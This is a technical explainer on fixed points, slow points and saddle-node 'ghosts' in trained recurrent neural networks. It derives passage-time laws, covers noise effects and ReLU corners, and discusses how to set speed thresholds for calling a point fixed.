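# Slow points and bifurcation ghosts in trained recurrent networks

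## What slow points and ghosts are

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units whose outputs feed back into the network, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity a moment before. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that stays the same, and a slow point is one that changes very slowly. A ghost is a slow region that remains where two fixed points have met and vanished. Researchers train recurrent networks on tasks that unfold in time, such as holding a cue in memory or waiting before a response. The training specifies the output but not how the network produces it. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) began the practice of searching a trained network for fixed and slow points to find out how it produces its output.

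### The network as a rule of motion

A common form of the network is

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + input.

Here x is the list of the units' activities. The term −x pulls each activity back towards zero. The function tanh squashes each activity into the range from −1 to 1, and the entry W_ij of the matrix W is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. Some authors put W inside the tanh, which changes the formulas below but not the ideas.

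The state of a network with N units is a point in N-dimensional space, with coordinates given by the list x. F(x) denotes the right-hand side of the equation. F assigns an arrow to every state, and the state follows these arrows along a path called its trajectory. The length of the arrow is the speed. Analysts usually work with half the squared speed, q(x) = ½|F(x)|², which is zero exactly where the speed is zero. Unlike the speed, q has no kink there, which makes it easier to minimise numerically.

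A fixed point is a state at which the speed is exactly zero under a given constant input. The input must be specified because a different input gives a different F. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by its own constant input. Each input had its own fixed point, which disappeared when the input was removed.

To know what happens near a fixed point one needs the Jacobian J, the table of partial derivatives of F. Its entry in row i and column j tells how much the rate of change of unit i alters when the activity of unit j rises a little. For the network above that entry is W_ij(1 − tanh²(x_j)), with a further −1 on the diagonal. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning, and the factor of stretching is the eigenvalue λ. A small displacement from the fixed point along an eigenvector changes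 in proportion to e^(λt), so it dies away if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. (Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which add a rotation; the real part then decides between growth and decay.)

*Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (Koch and Nandan, 2026) gives the usual classification of fixed points by the eigenvalues of the linearized dynamics. A fixed point is stable, or an attractor, if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and a repeller if all have positive real parts. If some are negative and others positive, it is a saddle, which attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. If an eigenvalue has zero real part, the linear terms no longer determine stability. Such eigenvalues typically appear at bifurcations, the parameter values at which the arrangement of fixed points changes.

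### How two fixed points leave a ghost

The smallest model in which fixed points vanish has one variable:

dx/dt = r + x².

The constant r is the scale parameter. When r is negative, the right-hand side is zero at x = −√(−r) and x = +√(−r). Between these two fixed points x decreases, and outside them it increases, so the left one attracts and the right one repels. As r rises to zero, they move together and merge at the origin into a single half-stable point, which attracts states on its left and repels states on its right. When r is positive, the right-hand side is positive everywhere, so there is no fixed point. This merging and disappearance of the fixed points is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

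The speed, however, changes only gradually with r. At r = 0.01 the state moves at 0.01 when it is at the origin and at 1.01 when it is at x = 1, about a hundred times faster. A state that arrives from the left therefore crawls past the origin before it gets away, and it takes longer the smaller r is. The slow stretch is the ghost. As Koch and Nandan point out, the flow keeps the direction it had at the bifurcation: states still come in from the left and still leave to the right. What has gone is the place to stop, and every trajectory that enters must eventually leave. (There is no generally accepted formal definition of a ghost, and the rival ones disagree about some cases.)

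*Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (Zheng, Beck and colleagues, 2024) shows the same event on a graph of q, where q = ½(r + x²)². For negative r, the graph touches zero at the two fixed points and has a small hump between them. The two zeros merge at r = 0. For positive r, the graph has a single minimum at the origin, with height ½r². A search that minimises q will therefore find a ghost in much the same way as it finds a fixed point, and only the value of q at the minimum distinguishes the two.

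*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) gives the standard reason the quadratic form applies widely: close to a local minimum, most functions are nearly quadratic. We can check this with a network of one unit with a self-connection of 2, which follows dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + I, where I is a constant input. At I = 0.5 there is an attractor near −1.10, a repeller near −0.67 and another attractor near 2.47. As I rises to about 0.533, the first two meet at −0.88. At I = 0.55 only the rightmost attractor remains, and a state that starts at −2 slows to a speed of about 0.017 near −0.88 before it goes on. The amount by which I exceeds 0.533 corresponds to r, apart from a constant factor. In larger networks r depends on all the weights together, so it can't be determined from any single weight.

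Extra dimensions don't change the picture much either. Kartofelev's lecture notes, *Classification of bifurcations in 2-D systems* (2024), observe that the bifurcation takes place along one line, while in the other directions the flow approaches that line or leaves it. In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) work out the case that matters most for trained networks, in which every other direction attracts. Nearby trajectories then collect in a narrow channel, and motion along it again obeys dx/dt = r + x², after rescaling and up to higher-order terms. They use "bottleneck" more broadly, for any compact region around a minimum of speed, whatever produced it.

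### Small speed and least speed

"Slow point" has two meanings in this literature. In the loose sense, it is any state where q is small but not zero. In the strict sense, which Dinc and colleagues adopt, it must also be a local minimum of q, so the state moves faster at every nearby point.

Having a small q and being a local minimum of q do not imply each other. Every fixed point is surrounded by states with small q that are not minima, because q keeps falling towards the fixed point. A search that stops as soon as q drops below a cutoff can report one of these states and miss the fixed point next to it. There can also be local minima of q where the network's state still moves too quickly to delay anything. To find fixed points and ghosts, Sussillo and Barak ran the minimisation until q stopped decreasing. To collect slow points in the loose sense, they stopped it once q fell below a chosen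 cutoff.

A minimum of q must satisfy a condition on its gradient, and working that condition out shows what kinds of minimum there can be. Since q is half the sum of the squares of the components F_k, its derivative with respect to x_i is the sum over k of F_k times ∂F_k/∂x_i. In matrix form,

∇q = JᵀF,

where Jᵀ is the Jacobian with rows and columns exchanged. At a minimum this vector must be zero, which can happen in three ways.

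The simplest is F = 0. The state is then a fixed point and q has its lowest possible value.

J can also be zero in every entry. For the network equation above, this requires that different units have no connections between them and that every unit excite itself with a strength of at least 1. The one-unit network of the previous example meets this requirement because its Jacobian is a single number, but a trained network with hundreds of interconnected units does not.

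That leaves the case in which F and J are both non-zero and yet JᵀF = 0. Equivalently, FᵀJ = 0, so F is a left eigenvector of J with eigenvalue zero. Sussillo and Barak judged this condition much less demanding than a zero Jacobian and hence the most common source of local minima in recurrent networks. To first order, a small displacement δ changes F by Jδ, which is at right angles to F for every δ because FᵀJ = 0. A small change at right angles to a vector turns it without altering its length, to first order. The speed, which is the length of F, therefore has zero slope in every direction, as it must at a local minimum.

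In their statement of the condition Sussillo and Barak leave out the word "left" and write only that the velocity is a zero eigenvector of the Jacobian. Read in the ordinary way this would mean JF = 0, which is a different equation unless J is symmetric. Their own illustration could not reveal the slip. It is a system of two variables with a parameter a,

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a), dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂,

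which has two fixed points for a below zero and a ghost for a slightly above zero. At the ghost the Jacobian has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). It is symmetric, its eigenvalues are 0 and −2, and F lies along (1, 1), which is a zero eigenvector from the left and from the right alike.

A slightly different example shows why the order of multiplication matters. In the system dx₁/dt = r + x₁² and dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂, with r small and positive, the speed is least at the origin, where F = (r, 0) and the Jacobian J has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). There FᵀJ = (0, 0), as a minimum of speed requires, but JF = (0, r), which is as long as F. An analyst who tested candidates with JF = 0 would therefore wrongly reject this ghost. The slow channel runs along the right zero eigenvector of J, (1, 1), whereas F at the slowest point lies along (1, 0). The weight matrix of a trained network is hardly ever symmetric,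 so an analyst should expect the two directions to differ.

To guarantee a minimum, the second derivatives of q must also be positive in every direction, because the gradient is zero at the top of a hump too. These second derivatives are the sum of JᵀJ and a curvature term, which multiplies F by its curvature. JᵀJ is never negative, but it is zero along the right zero eigenvector, which is the direction of the slow channel, so the sign there depends only on the curvature term. For dx/dt = r + x², this term equals 2r at the origin, which is positive for the ghost (r > 0) and negative for the hump between two fixed points (r < 0).

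### Why look for slow points at all

Before 2013, the obvious ways of finding fixed points missed saddles. Running a network forward leads to its attractors, and running the equation backwards in time leads to its repellers. Minimising q from many starting states finds all three kinds. Sussillo and Barak took the starting states from trajectories the network followed while performing its task, then examined the Jacobian at each point they found.

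In their first large example, a network of 1,000 units had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input lines, which makes eight possible memories. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. As they increased the size of one pulse in small steps, the state came closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the other memory.

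Fixed points alone would not have explained their last example well. The network received pulses of varying size at random times and had to output the average of the latest two. A perfect solution would hold two numbers forever on a plane made entirely of attracting fixed points. The trained network, which had 100 units, had only two true fixed points and a two-dimensional sheet of states with q below 10⁻⁴. States on the sheet drifted when the network ran for 1,000 seconds, but the drift hardly mattered over a normal trial of about 30 seconds.

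This supports their simplest reason for studying slow points, which is that tasks last a finite time and a network need only hold still for as long as the task requires. They also argue, without measuring it, that noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one. This is hard to dispute where the noise moves the state further than the drift does. Slow points can also funnel trajectories. In the two-variable system above, states from a wide area converge onto one path past the ghost, although the system has no fixed point. Finally, trained networks and brains are imperfect, and an analysis that recognises only exact fixed points may miss a slightly damaged structure. Random errors added to the weights of the averaging network raised q across the sheet and made the output drift more, but the sheet stayed roughly where it had been and the mean squared error stayed below 0.01.

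Near a fixed point, Jδ approximates F well for small displacements δ. At a slow point, F also includes a small constant term, the velocity at that point, so the approximation is useful only where Jδ is larger than both this constant and the curvature terms. Sussillo and Barak found the constant negligible in practice, which is probably fair for a memory. For a ghost, dropping the constant would be a mistake, because Jδ is zero along the slow channel, and without the constant and the curvature terms the approximate network's state would never leave.

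The method has since become routine. Golub and Sussillo (2018) released *FixedPointFinder*, a software toolbox for it, and *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) applies the same approach to the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent model that classifies images in discrete ticks. In that model, the state was on average seven times closer to the previous tick's fixed point than to the current tick's. This illustrates that fixed points can organise the motion of a state that is not at one.

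### Networks that reduce to a few variables

Nobody can draw F for a network of hundreds of units, so much of the evidence about ghosts comes from low-rank networks, where F can be drawn. The theory of these networks goes back to *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) by Francesca Mastrogiuseppe and Srdjan Ostojic, which studied weight matrices with a simple structured part.

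In the simplest case, rank one, two lists of N numbers, m and n, determine the entire matrix: W_ij = m_i n_j / N. The recurrent term W tanh(x) is then always a multiple of m, however complicated x may be. The network can push its own state along that one direction only, and the term −x wipes out any activity that neither the recurrence nor the input keeps up. With a constant input I the state soon has the form x = κm + I, where κ is a single number, and substituting this into the network equation gives

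dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ n_i tanh(m_i κ + I_i).

In a plot of the right-hand side against κ, fixed points are where the curve crosses zero, and a ghost is where it comes close to zero and turns back.

*Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) extends this result to higher ranks. If W is a sum of R such products, R variables plus one for each input describe the network. This description is exact for a network of any finite size once activity outside the directions those variables measure has decayed. Low rank limits the number of variables, but with enough distinct populations of units, a rank-R network can still approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system over a bounded region.

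Findings from these networks may carry over to ordinary ones, but this needs to be checked for each network. Dinc and colleagues note that networks trained without any limit on rank often arrive at low-dimensional solutions anyway, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) suggests that such networks may rely on a low-rank component of their full connectivity. One check is to keep only the leading components of W and see whether the network still does its task.

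## Calculating how long a ghost holds the state

Near a ghost that attracts in every direction but one, the state's position x along the remaining direction follows dx/dt = r + x², with r small and positive. Solving this equation exactly gives the passage time, which is the time a trajectory takes to cross the slow region.

### Solving the equation

Dividing by r + x² puts time on one side and position on the other: dt = dx/(r + x²). With x = √r·u, the right-hand side becomes (1/√r) du/(1 + u²), and the integral of 1/(1 + u²) is arctan u. The time from x₀ to x₁ is therefore

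t = (1/√r) [arctan(x₁/√r) − arctan(x₀/√r)].

The arctangent approaches −π/2 far to the left and +π/2 far to the right, so a trajectory that travels from far left to far right takes π/√r. One that starts at the origin, where the speed is lowest, and leaves far to the right takes half as long.

| r | √r | From the centre, π/(2√r) | Full passage, π/√r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 31.4 |
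| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 157 | 314 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,571 | 3,142 |

In the network equation used so far, time is measured in multiples of the time constant with which a unit's activity decays on its own. If that constant is 10 milliseconds, a ghost with r = 0.0001 holds the state for about three seconds.

The square root comes from the width of the slow stretch. The speed doubles from r at x = 0 to 2r at x = ±√r, so the slow stretch is about 2√r wide, and crossing it at a speed of about r takes a time of order 1/√r. Exactly half of the full passage time falls between −√r and +√r. If r becomes a hundred times smaller, the slowest speed falls by a factor of a hundred, but the slow stretch also shrinks by a factor of ten, so the delay grows only tenfold.

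Real trajectories start and end at finite distances, which barely shortens the passage if they start well to the left. Going from −1 to 1 takes about 2 units less than the full passage, whatever the value of r. But the delay depends strongly on the starting point when that point is near the centre. At r = 0.0001, a state placed at x = 0.05 leaves after about 20 units, one placed at 0 after 157, and one placed at −0.05 after 294. A network that sets its state close to the ghost must therefore place it to within about √r for a reliable delay.

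*Predicted power laws for delayed switching of charge-density waves* (Strogatz and Westervelt, 1989) is a standard physical source for the law. A charge-density wave is a periodic ripple of electrons in a solid. Impurities hold it in place until the electric field exceeds a threshold. Just above the threshold, the wave starts to slide only after a delay, which ranged from about 0.1 to 1,000 microseconds in experiments. In two of the paper's three models, a stable point and a saddle merge at the threshold. Numerical integration of both models gave a delay proportional to ε^(−1/2), where ε is the fraction by which the field exceeds the threshold. Close to the threshold, r is proportional to ε, so this is the same law. In one of the two models, though, the exponent held only very near the threshold, and further away the delay changed more slowly with ε.

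They did not claim the scaling was new, and noted that it also appears in the theory of intermittency, where a system alternates between regular motion and irregular bursts. Kuehn's *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (2008) names a 1980 paper on intermittency by Pomeau and Manneville as one of the earliest references for the scaling.

### Reducing a network to one variable

To use the formula on a network of hundreds of units, an analyst needs the value of r. Dinc and colleagues obtain it by expanding F around the ghost. Let x* be the ghost and v the vector of length 1 that points along F(x*). Since FᵀJ = 0 at a minimum of speed, vᵀJ = 0 as well. Write the displacement from x* as z = κv + z⊥, where κ is the distance travelled along v and z⊥ is at right angles to v. The rate of change of κ is then

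dκ/dt = vᵀF(x* + z) = |F(x*)| + vᵀJz + quadratic terms + …

The constant term is the minimum speed, γ. The linear term is zero for every z, including displacements to the side, because vᵀJ = 0. This leaves only γ and a quadratic term.

The quadratic terms still involve all the coordinates of z⊥, and this is where the other directions have to be stable. To first order z⊥ follows dz⊥/dt = Jz⊥ + κJv. If every eigenvalue of J except the zero one has a negative real part, z⊥ settles quickly to a value proportional to κ. The whole displacement is then κu, where u is the right zero eigenvector of J, the direction of the slow channel, scaled so that vᵀu = 1. Every quadratic term is now a multiple of κ², and

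dκ/dt = γ + βκ².

The coefficient β is half the second derivative of vᵀF along u, so it measures how sharply the speed rises on either side of the minimum. Setting x = βκ turns the equation into dx/dt = γβ + x², so r = γβ and the full passage time is π/√(γβ). Dinc and colleagues also show that the expansion can stop at the quadratic term, because κ is of order √r inside the bottleneck. The quadratic term is then about as large as the constant, while the cubic term is smaller by a factor of √r.

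The one-unit network dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + 0.55 is a test case for the quadratic approximation. At its slowest point, γ = 0.0172 and β = 0.707, which gives r = 0.0121 and a full passage time of 28.5. For a trajectory from x = −2 to x = 0, the approximation predicts 25.7, close to the value of about 26.2 from numerically integrating the full equation, even though r isn't especially small.

The minimum speed alone therefore does not determine the delay. If two ghosts have the same γ but one has four times the β of the other, the one with the larger β holds the state for half as long. This is one difficulty with judging slow points by a speed threshold.

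A single unstable direction can shorten the delay. Suppose r = 0.0001 and one sideways direction has an eigenvalue of +0.1. A state that enters 0.001 off the channel in that direction will be one unit away after ln(1000)/0.1, or about 69 time units, less than a quarter of the 314 it would otherwise take to pass through. This is compatible with Kuehn's statement that the square-root law holds in any number of dimensions, because the statement describes motion along the channel, not whether a trajectory stays there. Koch and Nandan classify ghosts with unstable directions as non-attracting because such ghosts repel most trajectories.

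The stability condition printed by Dinc and colleagues needs a small correction. It covers only left eigenvectors of J that are orthogonal to v, and when J is not symmetric there may not be any. For example, in the system dx₁/dt = r + x₁² and dx₂/dt = x₁ + x₂, v = (1, 0) at the origin and J has eigenvalues 0 and 1. The left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is (1, 1), which is not orthogonal to v, so the printed condition misses the unstable direction. The condition works if it refers to right eigenvectors instead, because those with non-zero eigenvalues are always orthogonal to v. In practice, it is enough to check that every eigenvalue of J except the zero one has a negative real part, which is also what the derivation uses.

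Dinc and colleagues assume that β is non-zero. It must also be positive, because x* is a minimum of q. The second derivative of q along u comes only from the curvature term. It is γ times the second derivative of vᵀF, so it equals 2γβ, or 2r. This must be positive at a non-degenerate minimum, and γ is positive because it is a speed, so β must be positive.

This also gives a second way to measure r, as half the curvature of q along u. The measurement requires the full second derivatives of q. Sussillo and Barak sped up their minimisation by keeping only the JᵀJ term, which works well for finding the point but is zero along u, the direction that determines the delay.

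### A ghost in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak's small example shows the whole calculation:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a), dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

For a slightly above zero the minimum of q is at x₁ = ½, x₂ = ½ + a/2. Substituting these values makes both components of F equal to −a/2, so γ = a/√2 and q = a²/4. The Jacobian there has the eigenvalues 0 and −2. (The paper prints −√2 for the second one, but multiplying its eigenvector (1, −1) by the Jacobian gives (−2, 2).)

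Because J is symmetric, u and v coincide, and both equal −(1, 1)/√2. The only curved term in F is −x₁², whose second derivative along u is −1. Multiplying by the first component of v and halving gives β = 1/(2√2). Then r = γβ = a/4, and the passage time is

π/√(a/4) = 2π/√a.

For a = 0.01 this is about 63, whereas displacements across the channel shrink with a time constant of ½.

A shorter argument confirms the factor of 2. Adding the two equations gives exactly d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = −(a + (x₁ − ½)²). Once the state is in the channel, x₁ and x₂ move almost together, so the left-hand side is roughly 2 dx₁/dt. The state therefore moves at about half the speed that a + (x₁ − ½)² alone would produce, and the passage takes about 2π/√a instead of π/√a.

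Sussillo and Barak's linear expansion around this point has a constant drift and no curvature. It describes the flow near the ghost correctly but can't give the passage time. At the constant speed a/√2, a state would take a time proportional to 1/a to cover a fixed distance, which is far too long when a is small.

### Delay at a saddle

A saddle also slows the state down, in a different way. Along its unstable direction the distance y from the saddle's stable manifold, the set of states that flow into the saddle, grows as dy/dt = λy, where λ is the positive eigenvalue. A state that enters at a distance δ and leaves at a distance d therefore stays for

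T = (1/λ) ln(d/δ),

as *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (2014) derives. With λ = 1 and d = 1, a state that enters at δ = 0.01 stays for 4.6 time units, and one that enters at δ = 0.000001 stays for 13.8. To stay for 314 units, as at a ghost with r = 0.0001, it would have to enter within about 10^(−136) of the stable manifold. The delay also varies from one trajectory to the next, because each enters at its own δ. At a ghost, all the trajectories that come from well to the left take nearly the same time.

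This comparison assumes that λ is not small. Just before a saddle-node bifurcation, the repelling point repels weakly. For r = −0.0001, it lies at x = 0.01 and has an eigenvalue of 0.02. A state that starts 0.001 to its right needs about 152 time units to get away, nearly as long as a state that starts at the centre of the ghost with r = +0.0001.

In the third model of Strogatz and Westervelt, such a saddle produces the entire delay. At the threshold, the model's resting state turns into a saddle instead of vanishing, and the saddle's unstable eigenvalue is proportional to ε. The predicted delay is proportional to 1/ε, with a logarithmic correction, and their simulation gave an exponent of −0.93. So a delay that grows as a power of some parameter points to a ghost only if the exponent is about −½ and r changes in proportion to the parameter.

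### Delay at a sharp corner

The square-root law also needs a smooth minimum. Kuehn varied its shape by studying dx/dt = r + |x|^p for different powers p. For p = 4, a flatter minimum than usual, the delay grows as r^(−3/4). For p = 1 it grows only as the logarithm of 1/r, and for p below 1 it stays finite even as r goes to zero.

The case p = 1 matters for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. Kuehn does not discuss neural networks, and the application to them is a calculation made here. Take a single ReLU with a self-connection of 2 and a constant input r:

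dx/dt = −x + 2 max(0, x) + r.

For positive x the right-hand side is r + x, and for negative x it is r − x. The equation is therefore exactly dx/dt = r + |x|. Going from −1 to 1 takes twice the integral of 1/(r + x) from 0 to 1, which is

T = 2 ln(1 + 1/r).

For r = 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001, this gives delays of 9.2, 18.4 and 27.6. Dividing r by 100 adds 9.2 to the delay, whereas at a smooth ghost it would multiply the delay by ten.

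The difference comes from the slope of F. In the ReLU network, the slope is −1 everywhere to the left of the corner and +1 everywhere to the right, however small r is, so no eigenvalue comes near zero. The state approaches the corner as it would an ordinary attractor and leaves it as it would an ordinary repeller, which is why the time it spends there depends logarithmically on r.

A ReLU network can still produce long delays, but only with shallow slopes. If the speed is r + s|x|, the time from −1 to 1 is (2/s) ln(1 + s/r). With r = 0.000001, a slope s of about 0.07 gives a delay of more than 300. A network with many units could also imitate a smooth minimum by placing many slight corners close together. The square-root law should then hold approximately until √r becomes as small as the spacing of the corners. The analyst should therefore measure the passage time for any particular ReLU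 network rather than rely on π/√r.

### Noise on both sides of the bifurcation

Without noise, a state that arrives from the left gets through only if r is positive. Noise makes this change at r = 0 gradual. The noise consists of random kicks to x of strength g, which on their own would spread the state by g√t in time t.

It helps to picture the state as sliding down a landscape V(x) = −rx − x³/3, whose downhill slope is r + x². When r is negative, the landscape has a valley at −√|r| and a hilltop at +√|r|. The heights there are −(2/3)|r|^(3/2) and +(2/3)|r|^(3/2), so the barrier is (4/3)|r|^(3/2). It shrinks faster than |r| itself: for r = −0.0001 it is only about 0.0000013. If the barrier is high compared with the noise, the classical formula of Kramers (1940) gives the mean escape time

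T ≈ (π/√|r|) exp(8|r|^(3/2) / (3g²)).

The factor in front of the exponential equals the time the state would take to pass through a ghost at the same distance on the other side of the bifurcation.

Hathcock and Sethna (2019), in *Reaction rates and the noisy saddle-node bifurcation*, found an exact expression for the mean time from far left to far right, valid for either sign of r:

T = 2^(1/3) π² g^(−2/3) [Ai²(−s) + Bi²(−s)], with s = 2^(2/3) r / g^(4/3).

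Ai and Bi are the Airy functions, two standard functions that most numerical software includes. Their simulations agreed closely with it. The formula gives the following mean times for a ghost, for the bifurcation point and for a weakly stable point:

| Noise g | Ghost, r = 0.0001 | r = 0 | Weakly stable, r = −0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 314 | no escape | no escape |
| 0.001 | 306 | 627 | 5,260 |
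| 0.003 | 238 | 301 | 410 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 135 | 143 |

At g = 0.001, the weakly stable point holds the state 17 times as long as the ghost does. At g = 0.01, the two times differ by about a tenth, so it would be hard to tell from the average delay alone which side of the bifurcation the network was on. The times become similar once |r| is well below g^(4/3). This quantifies Sussillo and Barak's remark that noise can make a slow point and a fixed point indistinguishable.

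The spread of the times is more informative than their mean. Hathcock and Sethna show that escape times over a high barrier are exponentially distributed, so their standard deviation equals their mean. For a ghost in weak noise, the distribution is close to normal, and a first-order calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 g/r^(3/4) times the mean.

In *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2023) compared ghosts with saddles by adding noise to simulations of dx/dt = α + x², dy/dt = −y. They measured how long the state stayed where q was below 0.01, with 30 runs at each noise level. Near the saddle, at α = −0.4, the time fell steadily as the noise increased. The logarithmic formula predicts this, because noise pushes the state off the stable manifold and so limits how small δ can be. At the ghost, with α = 0.01,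 the time stayed constant over two orders of magnitude of noise and halved only when the noise strength reached about 0.1.

They conclude that ghosts are robust to noise in a way that saddles are not. The contrast is real, but how much noise a ghost tolerates depends on its r. The formula of Hathcock and Sethna implies that noise starts to matter at about g = r^(3/4). For r = 0.01 this is 0.03, which agrees reasonably well with the simulation. It falls to 0.001 for r = 0.0001 and to about 0.00003 for r = 0.000001, so a ghost that holds the state ten times as long tolerates about a thirtieth as much noise. Their saddle was also far from the bifurcation, with an unstable eigenvalue of about 1.3, and a saddle with a smaller unstable eigenvalue would have held the state for longer.

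Koch and colleagues also built loops in which the state visits several slow regions in turn. They matched a loop of ghosts to a loop of saddles so that the average time spent at each differed by less than 1% at the lowest noise level. As they raised the noise, the period of the saddle loop fell steadily, while that of the ghost loop hardly changed over a wide range. They then moved the ghost loop slightly across the bifurcation, to α = −0.002, which turned its four ghosts into weakly stable points. The state now needed strong noise to move around the loop, and the period became very sensitive to the noise level, as expected from the exponential in Kramers's formula.

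Applying these results to a network requires converting the noise as well as r. If every unit receives independent noise of strength σ, the noise along v also has strength σ. The rescaling x = βκ multiplies it by β, so g = βσ. For the one-unit network above, with r = 0.0121 and β = 0.707, noise begins to alter the mean delay when σ is about 0.05.

These results assume that the noise at each moment is independent of the noise at any other. Hathcock and Sethna can handle noise whose strength varies with the state by changing coordinates, but they leave noise that is correlated over time to future work. The scaling is also different for intrinsic noise, which comes from random events within the system, such as individual births and deaths in a population. For two models of cooperation, *Semiclassical theory predicts stochastic ghosts scaling* (2023) derives a more complicated scaling law than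 the inverse square root.

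## Setting the speed threshold for calling a point fixed

A search for fixed points returns a list of states, each with its value of q, the quantity ½|F|² that the search minimises. Computers work with finite precision, so q is rarely exactly zero even at a true fixed point. The analyst therefore needs a speed threshold, a value of q below which a state counts as fixed. Since q is also very small at a ghost with a long delay, an analyst who sets a loose threshold will count such ghosts as fixed points. Setting a strict one can exclude the states in which a network keeps its memory.

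### How a search can end

Sussillo and Barak ran two kinds of search. The first ran until the optimiser reported success or failure. If it succeeded and q was about as small as the optimiser's tolerance, they called the state a fixed point. If it succeeded with a larger q, they called the state a ghost, because the search had settled in a local minimum of q above zero. This is a broad use of "ghost", since such a minimum can exist where no two fixed points ever met. The second kind of search stopped as soon as q fell below a chosen cutoff and gave slow points in the loose sense.

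The first rule works only if the tolerance is close to the smallest q that the optimiser can reach. Sussillo and Barak used a MATLAB optimiser and set the tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for two of their networks and 10⁻²⁷ for the third. The MATLAB documentation page *Tolerances and Stopping Criteria* recommends values above about 10⁻¹⁴ and warns that a tolerance below machine precision, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, effectively disables the stopping condition. Their searches therefore probably stopped for another reason, such as reaching the 10,000-iteration limit set for the third network.

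In that network, the two best minima had q of about 10⁻²¹, a million times the tolerance, so they are ghosts under a literal reading of the rule. Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that they may be, but call them fixed points because q is too small for the difference to matter in practice. The passage-time formula supports this choice. If the curvature coefficient β is about 1, a ghost with this q would hold the state for roughly 470,000 seconds, or more than five days, whereas a trial lasted about 30 seconds.

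### The moving-average network

The third network had 100 units and was trained to output the average of the last two pulses. Each pulse lasted one second and had a random value between −1 and 1, and the next followed 5 to 30 seconds later. A second input signaled when a pulse was present. After training, the mean squared error of the output was about 10⁻⁷.

Sussillo and Barak mapped the network's surface of slow points, where q is at most 10⁻⁴, by repeating the search with cutoffs from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴ and making 200 attempts at each. At each slow point, the Jacobian had two eigenvalues close to zero, and displacements in the directions of the other 98 died away quickly. A state pushed off the surface therefore returns quickly and then hardly moves.

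Both fixed points lie on this surface. One attracts from every direction along the surface, and the other attracts along one direction and repels along another. An analyst who accepted only these two points would find a single attractor and might conclude that the network can hold only one memory.

Sussillo and Barak used slow points with q of at most 10⁻⁷ as starting points for the 1,000-second runs that revealed the drift along the surface. The two fixed points shaped this drift.

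To test whether the slow points explain the computation, they also replaced the network with a patchwork of linear systems. At each time step, they found the nearest of 2,000 slow points and used the Jacobian and velocity there to calculate the next step. After a new pulse, the network has to store the pulse's value as the latest and move the previous latest value into the older slot. The mean squared difference between the patchwork and the full network was 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the moved one. These are typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, so the patchwork stores the new value well but moves the previous one only roughly.

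The 2,000 slow points had q just below 10⁻¹⁰. This cutoff was a compromise, because a stricter one improves the linear approximation at each point but leaves parts of the surface without points, while a looser one covers the surface but makes the approximation worse. The remaining errors probably come from the curvature of F between neighboring slow points. Drift can't explain them, since a state at q = 10⁻¹⁰ moves only about 0.0003 during the 20-second comparison, and the patchwork includes this motion anyway.

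The test with random errors in the recurrent weights used standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1, with 50 damaged networks at each level and 1,000 examples on each. The damaged network that still worked despite a higher q across its surface had errors with a standard deviation of 0.006, and it had also gained a fixed point away from the surface. A cutoff that captures the surface in the intact network could therefore miss much of it in a damaged one that still does the task.

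For this one network, Sussillo and Barak used a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ to draw the surface, 10⁻⁷ to choose starting points for the long runs and 10⁻¹⁰ to build the linear systems, and they called two points fixed at 10⁻²¹. Each value served a different purpose, so none is the correct threshold in general.

### Deriving a threshold from the task

If the purpose is memory, the task itself supplies a threshold. Suppose the state may drift by at most a distance δ during a time T. Its speed must then stay below δ/T, and since q is half the squared speed,

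q < δ²/(2T²).

To keep drift below δ = 0.1 over T = 30 seconds, q must be below about 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. A state with q = 10⁻⁴ moves at a speed of 0.014 and, at constant speed, would drift by 0.42 in that time. By this standard, the fastest states on the moving-average surface are too fast to hold a memory for a whole trial, while those with q = 10⁻⁷ would drift by only 0.013.

What counts as an acceptable δ depends on the output. If the output is z = Σ w_i tanh(x_i), plus a constant, it changes at the rate

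dz/dt = Σ w_i (1 − tanh²(x_i)) F_i,

and any drift for which this sum is zero does no harm. The moving-average network shows how much this can matter. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁷ is a typical output error of about 0.0003. If the output moved as far as the state did, such accuracy over 30 seconds would require q below about 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹, far below the 10⁻⁴ that some states on the surface reach. Either the network seldom visits those states for long, or most of the drift there does not reach the output. Calculating dz/dt along the trajectories would settle which it is.

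The formula also assumes constant speed, so it sets the threshold too high at a ghost. In the reduced equation dx/dt = r + x², the formula gives a maximum r of 0.1/30, or about 0.0033, for a state at the centre. But the state speeds up as it moves away from the centre, and with this r it leaves the bottleneck after about 27 time units. To keep the drift below 0.1 for the full 30 units, r must be below about 0.0016 and q below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the formula's limit.

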